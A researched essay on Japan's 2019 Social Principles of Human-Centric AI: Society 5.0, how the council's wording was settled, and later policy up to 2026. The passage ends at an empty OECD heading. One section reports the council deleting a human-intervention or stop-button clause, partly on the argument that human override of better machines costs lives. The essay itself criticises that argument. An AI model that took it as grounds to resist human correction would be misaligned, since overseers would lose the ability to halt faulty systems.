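# Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI and the Society 5.0 Vision

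## What is Society 5.0, and what would an "AI-Ready Society" look like?

The Japanese government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, a short policy document, in March 2019. A council of 25 experts from universities, companies and civic groups wrote it, and a council of ministers under the Chief Cabinet Secretary approved it. The document is soft law, meaning that it sets out what governments, companies and citizens should do but carries no legal penalty.

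A diagram in the English version, the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, shows four layers. At the top are three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Beneath them is the vision of an "AI-Ready Society", meaning a society that has changed its people, institutions and industries so that it can use AI safely and well. The third layer has seven social principles, on subjects ranging from human rights and privacy to fair competition, which the council addressed mainly to lawmakers and public bodies. For the bottom layer, the council asked developers and operators of AI to write their own principles, in keeping with the layers above. A draft of December 2018 offered about six examples, according to the minutes of the meeting that discussed it, the Cabinet Office's *第８回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), but the adopted text has none.

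All four layers serve a larger aim that the government calls Society 5.0, a future society that joins digital and physical space to solve social problems and grow the economy.

### Where Society 5.0 came from

A 1995 law requires the Japanese government to write a science and technology plan every five years. Society 5.0 made its official debut in the fifth plan, which officials drafted in 2015 and the cabinet adopted on 22 January 2016. The number comes from a simplified history of humankind, in which people lived first by hunting, then by farming, then by industry, and now live in an information society, the fourth stage. The society Japan hopes to build would be the fifth. The Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0* page officially defines it as "a human-centered society" that combines economic development with the solving of social problems by closely integrating cyberspace and physical space.

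Earlier plans had mostly chosen which technologies to fund. The second, for 2001 to 2005, directed research money to life sciences, information technology, environmental science, and nanotechnology and new materials. Carraz and Harayama trace how this changed in *Japan's Innovation Systems at the Crossroads*. The fourth plan started from problems, above all recovery from the 2011 earthquake. For the fifth, the executive members of the government's science council held brainstorming sessions and concluded that the hardest task was to prepare for a future nobody could foresee. Germany already had Industry 4.0, a response to the digital transformation of manufacturing, and Japan wanted something similar for the whole of society.

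Society 5.0 was meant to address Japan's low birth rate, ageing population, shortage of workers, emptying villages and rising public spending. The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI states that Japan is the first country to tackle many of these problems, and expresses the hope that others will learn from the result. There was also a commercial motive. The political scientist Carin Holroyd describes Society 5.0 as a joint plan for government, business and academia that would also secure Japan a leading place in the technological revolution.

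The emphasis changed in March 2021, when the cabinet adopted the sixth plan. The plan described Society 5.0 as sustainable, resilient against threats, and safe for its people, and as a place where individuals can find well-being in their different ways. This description omits economic development, which was half of the 2016 definition, although the older wording stayed in use alongside it.

### The loop between sensors, AI and people

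Society 5.0 works as a loop. Sensors and connected devices in homes, factories, fields and vehicles record data about the physical world. Networks carry the data into cyberspace, which in practice means large computers; *Society 5.0 Envisioned on the Frontispiece* (2023), from the education and science ministry (MEXT), gives supercomputers as its example. AI looks for patterns in the data and the results go back to people, organisations or machines, which act on them and so produce new data. Jan Krikke, in an essay for Asia Times, compares this to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature, checks it against the chosen setting, and adjusts the heating. He also cites the examples that Shinzo Abe, then prime minister, gave in a 2017 speech: finding patterns in medical data, maintaining factories better, and helping automated vehicles respond to the road.

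Most of the parts of Society 5.0 already existed in the information society. In the official account, the difference is that AI does the analysis instead of people. The Cabinet Office's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則」及び「ＡＩ戦略2019(有識者提案)」について* (2019), a set of slides on the Social Principles and a proposed AI strategy, describes an old society where people are overwhelmed by information and struggle to find what they need, and a new one where AI finds it for them. One may fairly doubt whether this amounts to a fifth kind of society or just a later stage of the fourth.

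Elderly care is a good test case because it is affected by both Japan's labour shortage and its ageing population. The proposed strategy called for connected devices and AI to lighten the load on care workers, and for an AI system that draws on skilled carers' knowledge, to be rolled out nationwide in 2019. Applied here, the loop might start with sensors in a care home that record how a resident sleeps and moves. Software that has learned from experienced carers would flag an abnormal night and alert the carer on duty, who would decide whether to check on the resident.

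MEXT (2023) includes "perfectly automated electric tractors" in its picture of Society 5.0, so in farming the result of the analysis can go straight to a machine, with no person involved. "Human-centred" therefore cannot mean that a person makes every decision. The Social Principles place the human role earlier, in the choice of purpose, stating that however much work people hand to machines, humans still have to answer the question "What are we using AI for?"

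The sixth plan extends this mechanism much further. Japan would build a digital twin of every element of society, which is a working data model of a real thing such as a factory or a city. Planners would redesign the model first and then change the real thing to match. This is a far bigger undertaking than installing a sensor in a care home, and it raises a harder question about who does the redesigning. The Cabinet Office says citizens will "play a central role in decision-making" but does not explain how.

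### What would have to change

The loop is meant to serve three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Under dignity, AI should be a tool with which people do more creative and demanding work. The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI reject a society in which people are "overly dependent" on AI, or in which someone uses AI to control human behaviour in the pursuit of efficiency. The December draft had warned against any dependence, and Hiroshi Nakagawa, a council member from the research institute RIKEN, objected that some dependence is unavoidable. Diversity and inclusion means that people with different backgrounds and ways of thinking can each pursue their own well-being. Sustainability covers climate change and other environmental problems, as well as social disparities, which the Social Principles expect new AI-based businesses to help close.

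An AI-Ready Society is one that has made the changes needed to benefit from AI. Noriko Kondo, who ran a study group on technology for older people, told the council in December 2018 that she found the term very hard to understand. Takao Nitta, the Cabinet Office official in charge, replied that the term was meant to convey that every field would have to change, and admitted that he did not know whether anyone abroad used it. The adopted text explains the term in a long footnote.

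The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI lists five areas of change and describes them as equally important. The drafters added that point after the chip maker Intel asked for it in the public consultation.

- **People.** Everyone should understand AI's strengths and weaknesses, and in particular be able to recognise three kinds of bias in data: statistical bias, bias that comes from social conditions, and bias that malicious users introduce.
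- **Social systems.** Health care, finance, insurance, transport and energy need a shared data infrastructure, so that their systems can connect and can adapt as AI develops.
- **Industry.** Companies should compete fairly and offer flexible ways of working, and more investment should go to startups.
- **Innovation.** Data of all kinds, including data about physical space, should be available instantly and securely in a form AI can analyse, and people who provide data should benefit from it.
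- **Governance.** Government, industry, universities and the public should jointly identify problems, assess impacts and decide on rules, and they should seek out people who have trouble making themselves heard.

The council's hardest argument in December was about work. The draft promised that AI would free people from simple and heavy labour. Hiroaki Kitano, the council's vice-chair and head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, pointed out that some people live by such work and are good at it. When a colleague suggested limiting the promise to work people do not want, Kitano answered that the jobs would disappear whether people wanted them or not, and asked where the workers were supposed to end up. Yutaka Hatori of the Japan Medical Association asked for a line on creating new jobs. The council responded mostly by cutting text. The passage on people now mentions only "highly creative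 and productive work", while "liberation from simple labor tasks" remains in brackets under social systems. The text lists inequality and social exclusion as possible results of AI, but it has no plan for people who lose their jobs beyond a later call for adult education.

### A destination without a timetable

This is a description of the future Japan would like to reach. It includes no alternative scenarios, such as AI advancing much faster than expected or the data infrastructure never getting built. It also gives no dates or probabilities, so its accuracy as a forecast would be hard to judge.

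Hatori noticed the gap and asked the council whether it was writing about the next year or two or about five or ten years ahead, because the answer would change a great deal. Osamu Sudoh, the chair, said that the text concerned the present and the next few years, and that later revisions would keep it up to date. But when the same meeting turned to a demanding passage on personal data, Sudoh said that such a society would be a long way off, if it came at all, and that the period in view varied from passage to passage. These two remarks, both recorded in the Cabinet Office minutes, are hard to reconcile. Readers of the adopted text cannot tell which demands apply now and which are for the distant future.

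The schedule was in a separate document, the proposed AI strategy, which set many dates, such as a 2019 rollout for the care system and a review from 2021 of the rules on AI in care. Separating the vision from the schedule was sensible enough, but it means that nobody can show the vision itself to be late or wrong.

### Objections to the vision

One objection to the title came from inside the council. At its last meeting, on 28 February 2019, Haruo Takeda, corporate chief engineer at Hitachi, reported on a talk he had given about the principles at a UNESCO forum on AI in Africa in December 2018. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議議事録* (2019), he had told the forum that some people blame the idea of putting humans at the centre for the damage to everything around it. He preferred "human-oriented AI society", a society for all human beings, "especially for the future ones".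 Takeda granted that the line was partly meant to catch attention, but said he had checked the idea with professors of philosophy. The minutes record no reply beyond Kitano's thanks, and the title did not change.

The value of sustainability partly answers Takeda's criticism, since it commits Japan to dealing with climate change. But the text still presents the environment as a problem for human society to manage, which is more or less what Takeda objected to.

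A more recent criticism is that "human-centric" has no measurable content. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) calls the concept "operationally vacuous" in the research literature on Society 5.0 and its European counterpart, Industry 5.0. In a review of 120 papers, 67 invoked human-centricity as a design principle. Of the 76 papers on Industry 5.0, only eight developed a measurement scale, and none of those measured a firm's human-centricity in a way that connected it to productivity.

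Espinal Maya proposes a replacement based on φ, the factor by which AI multiplies what workers produce. In the baseline model, φ depends only on D, the amount of AI a firm has installed. The new model adds W, five features of the workplace: the design of the AI's interface, who has authority to decide, how people and machines divide tasks, whether both learn from feedback, and the psychological and social conditions of work. A workplace is human-centric if and only if strengthening each feature raises φ, or ∂φ/∂Wₖ > 0 for all five. A 36-item questionnaire is meant to turn this into a score, but it has not yet been tested in the field.

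Espinal Maya does give a definition, but states openly that it is economic and not moral. In the Social Principles, dignity is a moral value that should hold even where it costs money. Read literally, the formula also tests whether a better workplace would pay off financially, not how good the present one is. The complaint is still sound, and it applies to the Social Principles as much as to the academic papers. None of the five areas of change comes with a threshold or an indicator, so there is no way to determine when Japan has become AI-ready.

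Another criticism is that the vision is techno-optimistic and hands machines the problems that politics has failed to solve. The drafters invited this criticism by calling AI "a key technology to rescue society" from ageing, depopulation and other problems on their first page. The best reply comes from Carraz and Harayama, who describe Society 5.0 as a move away from technology-led planning. They say that its goals are not only technological and that it invites citizens, entrepreneurs and non-governmental organisations to help shape the future. Krikke adds in Asia Times that AI in this scheme is a service inside the loop, which may improve how goals are pursued but does not choose them.

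Both replies are persuasive about what the planners intended, but they do less to show that these are problems better information can solve. A sensor can help one carer look after more residents, but it is much less clear what the loop does about a low birth rate, and the Social Principles offer no argument on this.

### Society 5.0 in the plan that began in 2026

The seventh science and technology plan, which the cabinet adopted on 27 March 2026, covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030 and has different priorities. *The Cabinet Approved 7th Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan* (2026), from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, lists three main pillars: a "revival of science", a focus on selected fields of technology, and closer ties between science and national security. The plan is the first to call for research on technology with both civilian and military uses, as Jiji Press reported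 in *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026), and it raises the five-year target for public and private investment from 120 to 180 trillion yen. Prime Minister Takaichi presented the plan as a way to make science and innovation "a growth driver", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Council for Science, Technology and Innovation* (2026).

None of the pillars describes a society. The Cabinet Office's January draft, *第７期「科学技術・イノベーション基本計画」（素案）* (2026), has a section on "the future society to aim for", but no heading in its first five chapters mentions Society 5.0. The July draft of the yearly strategy, in the Cabinet Office's *諮問第54号「統合イノベーション戦略 2026について」に対する答申（案）* (2026), opens with the slogan of turning research strength into national strength. Society 5.0 is no longer the leading idea in the government's science policy, ten years after it was introduced.

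## What do the seven principles say, and how was their wording decided?

Osamu Sudoh, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, chaired the drafting council. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, the vice-chair, also led a task force on AI at Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Eleven of the 25 members, including Kitano, held posts at companies such as Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and NTT Data. Most of the others came from universities and research institutes.

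The council met eight times in 2018, and the members wrote most of the text themselves. They were in a hurry by December, when Sudoh told a meeting that new wording for one principle had arrived at three that morning and that he had replied at about six. A public consultation from 15 January to 14 February 2019 drew 115 comments, 92 from ten organisations and 23 from eight individuals. The organisations named in the Cabinet Office minutes are all companies or trade associations, including Intel, IBM Japan, Fujitsu and the software industry group BSA.

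Kitano chaired the final meeting, on 28 February 2019, because Sudoh was away. Several passages were still undecided when it ended. The members left the final text to Kitano and Sudoh and could email comments until about 7 March, so the minutes do not cover the last stage of drafting.

Two weeks before that meeting, the government had moved the council from under the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council to under the council of ministers that was to approve the principles. Officials wanted the principles to become the view of the whole government, and the same ministers were preparing the national AI strategy. The science minister, Takuya Hirai, prepared slides for them in March, published by the Cabinet Office, in which the principles make up the strategy's section on ethics. The council still existed in December 2020, when the Cabinet Office revised its list of members.

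### What counts as AI

In *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), an opinion sent to the council, the AI company Preferred Networks pointed out that the meaning of "AI" changes over time. Search algorithms and parsing were once AI research and are now ordinary computing. If the council meant intelligent information systems in general, the company wanted it to specify which systems each discussion covered.

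The council instead took a broad view of AI, which the adopted text regards as "highly complex information systems in general". Kitano explained in December that nobody has a clear definition of AI and that it usually runs as one part of a larger system. If the principles covered AI alone, he said, people would argue fruitlessly over whether a given product contained any. An earlier draft had concentrated on systems that change themselves by learning from data. At the last meeting, Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN recalled that Hiroshi Maruyama, the council member from Preferred Networks, had objected that this left out programs that improve by playing against themselves.

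Several respondents to the consultation called the definition too broad and too vague. Nakagawa partly agreed, saying that wording this broad covers everything. Shinichi Urakawa of the insurer Sompo Japan suggested borrowing from the European Commission's expert group, which defined AI as systems that display intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and acting. Kitano thought the question might resolve itself, since hardly any advanced system would soon be without AI. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, the members left the matter for further work, and the broad wording stayed. It closes a loophole, but someone who runs a large payroll system cannot easily tell whether the principles apply to them, which would be a serious fault in a text with penalties.

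### Human rights and human judgement

Under the human-centric principle, AI must not infringe fundamental human rights. People must decide for themselves how to use it, and those who develop, supply and use it should be responsible for the consequences, depending on the nature of the problem. Systems should be easy enough to use that nobody is left behind. Society should also teach people to use AI properly, so that they don't become over-dependent on it or use it to manipulate others. The December draft already used "over-dependent" here, and the council changed the passage on dignity to match.

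The reference to human rights took longer to settle. A secretariat version had listed freedom, equality and other values. Koichi Hori, an engineering professor, replaced the list with the rights that the constitution guarantees, because a list might suggest that AI could infringe whatever was missing from it. Sudoh then added "Japan's" to make clear which constitution was meant. Kitano objected that the idea of human rights might expand, while Japan's constitution is almost impossible to amend.

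Takehiro Ohya, a law professor at Keio University, offered the December meeting two possible wordings. The first was "the constitution and international norms". Readers in each country would think of their own constitution, and international agreements would supply a common standard, including a right to privacy, which Japan's constitution does not list. The second was only "fundamental human rights", which would cause fewer disputes but would let a government claim that preserving national unity, for example, is a human right. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer, preferred the second, since a repressive state's constitution may deny religious freedom. Hori and Kitano preferred the first, and it prevailed. The adopted English text in the Cabinet Office version refers to rights guaranteed by "the Constitution and international standards". Because "Constitution" is capitalized, a foreign reader will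 probably take it to mean Japan's, which is not what Ohya intended.

The sentence about people deciding for themselves also changed. In November it required people to make their own judgement on what AI proposed or inferred. Kitano asked how that could apply to a self-driving car, which makes decisions continuously on the passenger's behalf. Taken literally, the requirement would mean that the passenger had to call out "brake" and "left". Urakawa said his company's staff used to check every insurance decision that its AI made. On simple contracts, the AI had become more accurate than the staff, so they now checked the algorithm rather than each decision.

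According to the Cabinet Office minutes of that meeting, Ohya answered by widening the idea of judgement. Getting into the car and offering it to the public are both decisions, and either can be a basis for responsibility. The alternative, he said, was to make AI a legal person, which would be useless unless it also owned property from which to pay damages. Maruyama therefore proposed a small change to the wording, so that it referred to using AI instead of to AI's proposals. Under the adopted sentence, people are expected to decide *how to use* AI, but not to approve each result.

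### The clause on human intervention

The same disagreement came back more sharply in February. In the consultation, JEITA, the trade association of Japan's electronics and IT industries, asked that people be able to intervene where appropriate, to restrain excessive automation. How much they could intervene would depend on the maturity of the technology and its effect on society. But JEITA's *SDGs・Society 5.0 実現のための人工知能の社会実装に向けて* (2018) had called for the active use of AI, while insisting that the public should understand that it is never perfect.

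The secretariat drafted a clause saying it was desirable to design systems so that people could step in and make a judgement. Takao Nitta of the Cabinet Office told the council that the EU's draft guidelines contained a similar idea, such as a stop button that lets a person halt a malfunctioning AI. He asked whether Japan should state it explicitly.

Kitano understood why someone might want the clause, and at first suggested adding a milder version as a separate bullet point, calling for a design that allows intervention in some circumstances. Nakagawa then argued that the clause rested on a view Japan did not share. He said Europeans still believed that AI was a tool people could fully control, and cited Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which he described as a right not to follow the result of automated profiling. The council saw AI as something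 much broader, closer to an environment than a tool, and wanted people to work with AI's decisions, not against them.

Hori added that researchers had begun to compare people and AI at avoiding aircraft collisions, and that AI usually did better. Yutaka Hatori of the Japan Medical Association (misprinted as "Hattori" in the English list of members) expected similar cases in medicine and thought the clause would be a step backwards. Kitano, whose position had hardened by then, said that where a system's quality is assured, requiring that people be able to intervene amounts to accepting lower quality, and in the end to accepting that people will die because of it. The council deleted the clause.

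Kitano made a strong argument against a duty to let a person overrule a better machine, but JEITA had not asked for such a duty. It wanted room to intervene "as appropriate", and Nitta's stop button was for a machine that had gone wrong. Kitano assumed that quality was assured, whereas the council itself warned in its security principle that AI cannot always cope with rare events or deliberate attacks, which is when a stop button would matter. The Cabinet Office minutes record no reply to this point, and nobody returned to Kitano's milder version. Urakawa's objection that the bullet points below already covered the intention was more modest and perhaps better. But those points state that people should decide how to use AI, which is little help to someone who needs to stop it.

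### Education and privacy

The education principle calls for basic teaching in AI, mathematics and data science for everybody, from early childhood to old age, and asks companies and citizens to share the work with schools. It sets the highest requirements for people with power over AI. Policymakers and managers must understand the technology accurately and know the ethics of using it, and developers should study social science, ethics and business as well as AI. Maruyama had asked for both requirements in December, when the draft dealt mostly with ordinary users. An earlier draft also said that data *may* contain bias. Tomoyuki Higuchi, who headed the Institute of Statistical Mathematics, corrected this, saying that all data contains some bias and that people can add more by the way they use it. The adopted text says schools should teach both of these points about bias.

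The privacy principle caused more difficulty. It starts from the fact that AI can infer a person's politics, finances and tastes from records of their behaviour. It says that AI systems, including those used by the government, should not use personal data in ways that infringe freedom, dignity or equality. AI that uses personal data should also have mechanisms to keep the data accurate and legitimate, and to let people be "substantially involved" in managing their data.

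Fukuoka read the December version of that last requirement as a company lawyer might. He thought it would prevent an advertising system from running unless its data were correct and each person had a say in it, which seemed to him to go beyond even the GDPR. Ohya, who shared responsibility for the passage, told the same meeting that the drafters had meant something far weaker than the GDPR. They had written "involved" rather than "in control" or "consenting", and a footnote explained that a group or a representative could act for someone such as a baby. Kitano warned that nobody reads footnotes. His worry was justified, since two lawyers on the same council had disagreed about whether the clause was stricter or weaker than the GDPR, and the adopted text in the Cabinet Office version has no such footnote.

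An anonymous company made the most useful comment on this principle. It said that a system that recommends books based on someone's taste in novels and one that estimates whether a borrower will default on a loan need not be equally accurate. If each were wrong about one person in twenty, the affected readers would get a poor suggestion and ignore it, but the loan system would refuse some applicants who would have repaid and approve others who would then fall into debt.

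The secretariat responded by adding that the care people take with data should depend on how important and sensitive it is. This works well for the loan example, but the book recommender may also involve sensitive data. A list of someone's books may reveal their politics or religion, and the principle counts beliefs among the most sensitive data. How the data is used therefore matters too, and on that the text has only a general line about reducing the risk when AI threatens to harm individuals.

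### Security, competition and the question of war

Under the security principle, society should weigh the added safety of automation against new risks, fund research on those risks, and avoid depending on a single AI system or a few. A consultation respondent disliked the draft's blunt statement that AI cannot always deal with rare events and attacks, and the secretariat softened it. Higuchi objected that the warning was meant to stop people from trusting AI beyond its abilities. Kitano agreed, and the adopted text keeps the warning but limits it to "currently available technologies".

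The principle of fair competition covers the abuse of concentrated AI resources by companies and states, but not the concentration itself. A company where AI resources are concentrated must not use its dominance to unfairly collect data or compete. A country in the same position must not collect data unfairly or infringe the sovereignty of others. Wealth and influence should also not flow unfairly to a few.

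Fukuoka, who drafted this part, had asked in November how holding data could infringe sovereignty at all. Kitano gave the example of Landsat, the American satellites that photograph the Earth's surface. Decades ago, he said, countries in Africa and South America had no access to Landsat images and could not see the state of their own harvests, while the big grain traders used the images to buy the crops very cheaply. AI could put a country in the same position with any of its main industries. Hori had a different reason for wanting the clause, which was to send a quiet message to China.

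Noriko Kondo suggested at the same meeting that the principles should also include a statement in favor of a world without war. Kazuto Ataka of Yahoo Japan replied that this would only restrict Japan, because attackers would attack anyway. Sudoh feared that such a statement would prevent agreement at the G20, the group of large economies where Japan hoped to present the principles. Kitano added that more precise weapons might kill fewer civilians, and that disarmament had its own forums. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, Kondo called this male thinking. Sudoh left the question open, and the adopted principles do not mention military use.

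### Fairness and explanation

The principle of fairness, accountability and transparency covers discrimination, explanation, public dialogue about the use of AI, and trust in it. The December draft had required data to be as complete and fair as possible. Urakawa said that ordinary companies could then hardly build anything, because even if a firm gives health sensors to all its staff, some will not wear them. Yutaka Kidawara, whose institute develops speech recognition, said that users ask why the system does not understand their dialect. He feared that under the draft, supporting one dialect might oblige him to support them all. He proposed judging fairness by what the designers had set out to do.

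The adopted text follows him: "Under AI's design concept, all people are treated fairly". Engineers can work with this wording, but the developer chooses the design concept, so a product built for standard Japanese meets the requirement even if a rural clinic later uses it with patients who speak something else. Kidawara also mentioned that recognition varies with the speaker's age. The adopted text lists age among the grounds on which AI must not discriminate without justification, but it does not settle whether such a difference in recognition is justified.

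The wording on explanation changed in a similar way. The draft called for a suitable explanation of how the AI system operates. Maruyama thought this far too detailed for a statement of principle, and Nakagawa doubted that anyone could explain such systems in a form people would understand. Kitano compared them to smartphones, which everybody uses even though about 99% of people would not understand an explanation of how they work. Ohya blamed the usual Japanese word for "accountability", which means a duty to explain, so readers take it to mean describing how the system works. He proposed that companies should instead explain how they make sure the results are appropriate.

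According to the Cabinet Office minutes, Hori, who had just returned from a G7 meeting in Montreal, reported that American companies resisted accountability for the process, while Europeans said it could not be ignored. The council mostly took Ohya's approach. The adopted text mentions three things to explain: when AI is in use, how its data is obtained and used, and what measures ensure that its results are appropriate. A bank that follows this would tell a loan applicant that a model had assessed them, where the data came from, and how the bank tests the model. None of the three items requires the bank to explain why the model turned down that particular applicant, which is probably what the applicant wants to know.

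### Innovation, and the comparison with Europe

The innovation principle reads more like industrial policy than ethics. It calls for researchers to move freely between universities and companies, for shared computing power, for better methods of testing AI, and for data that people can use across borders without anyone monopolising it. It also calls on the government to reform regulations that hinder these aims. At the last meeting, Nakagawa warned that the government might contradict itself, because Japanese law restricts sending personal data abroad. The adopted text makes the free use of data subject to privacy and security. The secretariat had also wanted the government to open its own data to AI analysis, but Kitano pointed out that the wording covered all government data without limit, and the adopted text omits the promise.

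Around the time the council was writing its principles, a group of European experts released a similar text. The Wheel's *Feedback Being Sought On Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) reports that the European Commission had appointed 52 experts from universities, business and civil society, who released draft ethics guidelines in December 2018. The council's secretariat compared the two texts and found them broadly alike, according to the Cabinet Office minutes. Japan's text was more specific about education. The European draft was more practical in several places. It called for building ethical and legal rules into a system's design, gave compensation and apology as examples of accountability, and included a checklist. Only Japan's text covered fair competition and innovation, and the secretariat suggested promoting these principles abroad as original to Japan.

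The seven principles were original to a point. Japan's council was writing mainly for the state, which makes competition policy and repeals regulations, while the European experts were writing for developers and users of AI, who do neither. The checklist is the more telling difference, because it gave companies in Europe something to work through, whereas Japan's council left companies to write their own principles.

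## What did later Japanese policy and the Hiroshima Process take from the principles?

Two Japanese ministries publish AI guidance for companies, which they trace back to the Social Principles. They also say that Japan has led discussions of AI at the G7, the G20 and the OECD. Some of these claims have much better support than others.

If a later text cites the Social Principles, its drafters knew them but did not necessarily draw on them, since officials also cite older documents out of politeness. Repeated wording is good evidence of influence when the wording is unusual, but "transparency" was in nearly every AI document of 2019, so repeating it proves very little. If the same people worked on both texts, that shows only that an idea could have passed from one to the other.

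### The AI strategy and its training targets

The government adopted its AI Strategy 2019 in June of that year, three months after the principles. The two share the same three values, and Kitano, who worked on the principles, was also one of three experts advising on the strategy. Cabinet Office slides from March 2019 present the two as one package, so it would be odd to say that the principles influenced the strategy.

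The clearest practical result was in education, where the strategy set yearly targets. About a million people would leave high school each year with the basics of mathematics, data science and AI. Half a million would graduate from universities and technical colleges with what the government calls AI literacy, and 250,000 would learn to apply AI in their own field. Japan would also train 2,000 experts a year, about 100 of them outstanding. The Council of Europe's English slides, *Japanʼs AI Strategy and Society Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2020), give 2025 as the deadline.

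Japan met the university targets, measured by the number of course places. The government certifies suitable courses, and by August 2025 there were 592 at the literacy level, with room for about 550,000 students a year, and 366 at the applied level, with room for about 250,000, according to the economy ministry's 2025 slides. These figures don't show how many students took the courses or how much they learned.

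A national survey suggests that the difference is large. *データサイエンスの遅れ大学も* (Keguan Japan, 2025) reports that 47% of university students said they had gained little or no knowledge or skill in mathematics, statistics and data science, while 89% said they had learned about their own subject. The figure is rough because only some 130,000 of the roughly one million students invited by the education ministry replied. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a system in which every graduate has AI literacy.

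The high school target is easier to meet formally, because Japan made a subject called Information I compulsory from 2022, and the pupils who started that year graduated in March 2025. The certification scheme covers only the two lower levels, so it can't be used to track the 2,000 experts. MEXT (2026) still lists that number as a target, and it is unclear whether Japan has reached it. Imagawa (2026), an education ministry official, pointed out in a talk that Japan ranked 65th of 69 economies for digital and technological skills in 2025. But most of the workforce left education before these courses existed, so the ranking is a poor test of them.

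It is unclear how much of this is due to the principles. The Cabinet Office of Japan report on the certification scheme cites them at the start of its background section, but Japan also had an obvious economic reason to train these people, regardless of the principles. A 2019 forecast for the economy ministry, which Imagawa also cites, put the possible shortage of advanced IT staff at 545,000 by 2030.

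Ichikawa (2025) describes repeated revisions to the strategy, including one in April 2022 that shifted its focus to putting AI systems to use. He blames these revisions on the structure of government, in which the Cabinet Office writes the strategy but relies on staff on short-term loan from other ministries.

### Guidance for companies

The drafting council had left companies to write their own principles. To help them, the economy ministry issued its *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* in 2021 and revised them in 2022. The guidelines describe a cycle in which a company analyses the risks, sets a goal, designs a management system, runs it, evaluates it, and starts again when circumstances change. A bank that uses AI in lending would first work out how a wrong refusal would harm an applicant. It would then decide how many errors to tolerate and put someone in charge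 of checking, and it would return to the first step whenever the law or the model changed.

In April 2024 the economy and communications ministries merged this text with two older ones from the communications ministry to form the AI Guidelines for Business, which are also soft law. The latest version, 1.2, dates from 31 March 2026 and was still current in August, according to the law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026). The ministries had found that AI agents and AI-driven machines were spreading, and their slides on the update mention requests for concrete examples of risks and remedies.

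This is the best-documented case of influence. The ministries state that they took the Social Principles as a foundation and restructured them in light of the OECD's principles and others from abroad. They repeat the passages on the three values almost word for word, including the warning against depending too much on AI. Some of the people are also the same. Sudoh chairs the council that approves updates, and Susumu Hirano, another member of the 2018 drafting council, is its vice-chair, as the communications ministry's slides show. MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第 32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第 30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026), the record of a joint meeting in March 2026, gives only surnames, but four of them (Ohya, Nakagawa, Ema and Kondo) match those of drafting council members.

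The guidelines have ten common principles where the Social Principles have seven.

| Social Principles (2019) | AI Guidelines for Business (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | Human-centric | Kept, with new points on disinformation and the environmental cost of large models |
| Education | Education and literacy | Kept, with more on companies training their own staff |
| Privacy | Privacy | Kept, mainly as compliance with data protection law |
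| Security | Security | Kept, but narrowed to tampering and attacks |
| Fair competition | Fair competition | Kept in a single sentence |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | Fairness; transparency; accountability | Split into three |
| Innovation | Innovation | Kept, without the call to reform regulation |
| No separate principle | Safety | Added |

Some of the principles kept their names but changed considerably. The fair competition principle no longer mentions countries or sovereignty, and under it companies need only try to keep competition fair. It is the only one of the ten with no detailed points beneath it. The privacy principle still ties the level of protection to the importance of the data, but it omits the requirement that people be "substantially involved" in managing their data.

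The newer guidelines are stricter on fairness and leave less to the designer. Companies should recognise that some bias is unavoidable and judge whether the remaining bias is acceptable given human rights and cultural diversity. A company whose speech recognition fails on a rural dialect, for example, would at least have to consider whether that failure is acceptable.

The safety principle comes from a different source, the communications ministry's 2017 draft on AI development, which was one of the texts the ministries merged and already had principles on safety and controllability. Human control probably returned through the same draft. The guidelines ask companies to make sure people can control a system where its nature and use call for it, and to consider having a person step in at suitable points so that results are not unfair. The drafting council had deleted a similar clause in February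 2019.

In 2018, Ohya objected to the usual Japanese translation of "accountability", and Kitano suggested using the English word in Japanese script. The Social Principles kept the usual translation, but the guidelines use the English word and define it as bearing legal and practical responsibility. Someone named Ohya is now deputy chair of the panel that does most of the work on updates, according to MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第 29 回） 議事概要* (2026). Ohya's objection may have influenced the guidelines' wording, but the 2017 draft had also used the English word, so the personal connection may not explain the choice.

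The Cabinet Office slides of March 2019 list the communications ministry's council among the bodies whose work fed into the Social Principles. Some of what later policy seems to have taken from the principles may therefore come from a source they share.

The guideline that the government issued in December 2025 under that year's AI law cites the principles more directly. Its English text names the Social Principles as the basis for its main elements (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026). One of these is that a human should make the final decision on "the scope and conditions for utilizing AI". This is very close to what the drafting council settled on after its argument about self-driving cars.

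### The Defence Ministry's AI vision

On 27 November 2026 the Defence Ministry published an AI vision that sounds similar to the Social Principles but probably has other origins. One of its five principles is that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", according to *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), a Kyodo report in The Straits Times. The ministry's previous policy required only that "human involvement must be ensured". Under the vision, the ministry should also avoid excessive dependence on particular technologies, products or vendors, which resembles the Social Principles' warning against relying on one AI system or a few.

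The resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Kyodo mentions no link to the 2019 text, and the drafting council had left military use out of it. Any army has its own reasons to keep people responsible, such as its chain of command and international humanitarian law, which the vision requires it to follow. The only overlap in people that the communications ministry's record shows is the Defence Ministry's attendance as an observer at the February 2026 panel meeting. The vision more likely drew on the Defence Ministry's own AI strategy of July 2024 and its June 2025 guideline on responsible AI in defence systems, both of which Yamaguchi (2026) describes.

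The vision also differs in content. It calls for human judgement in decision-making and warns against blindly accepting AI recommendations. This is closer to the November 2018 wording on human judgement, which the drafting council dropped.

### The OECD and the G20

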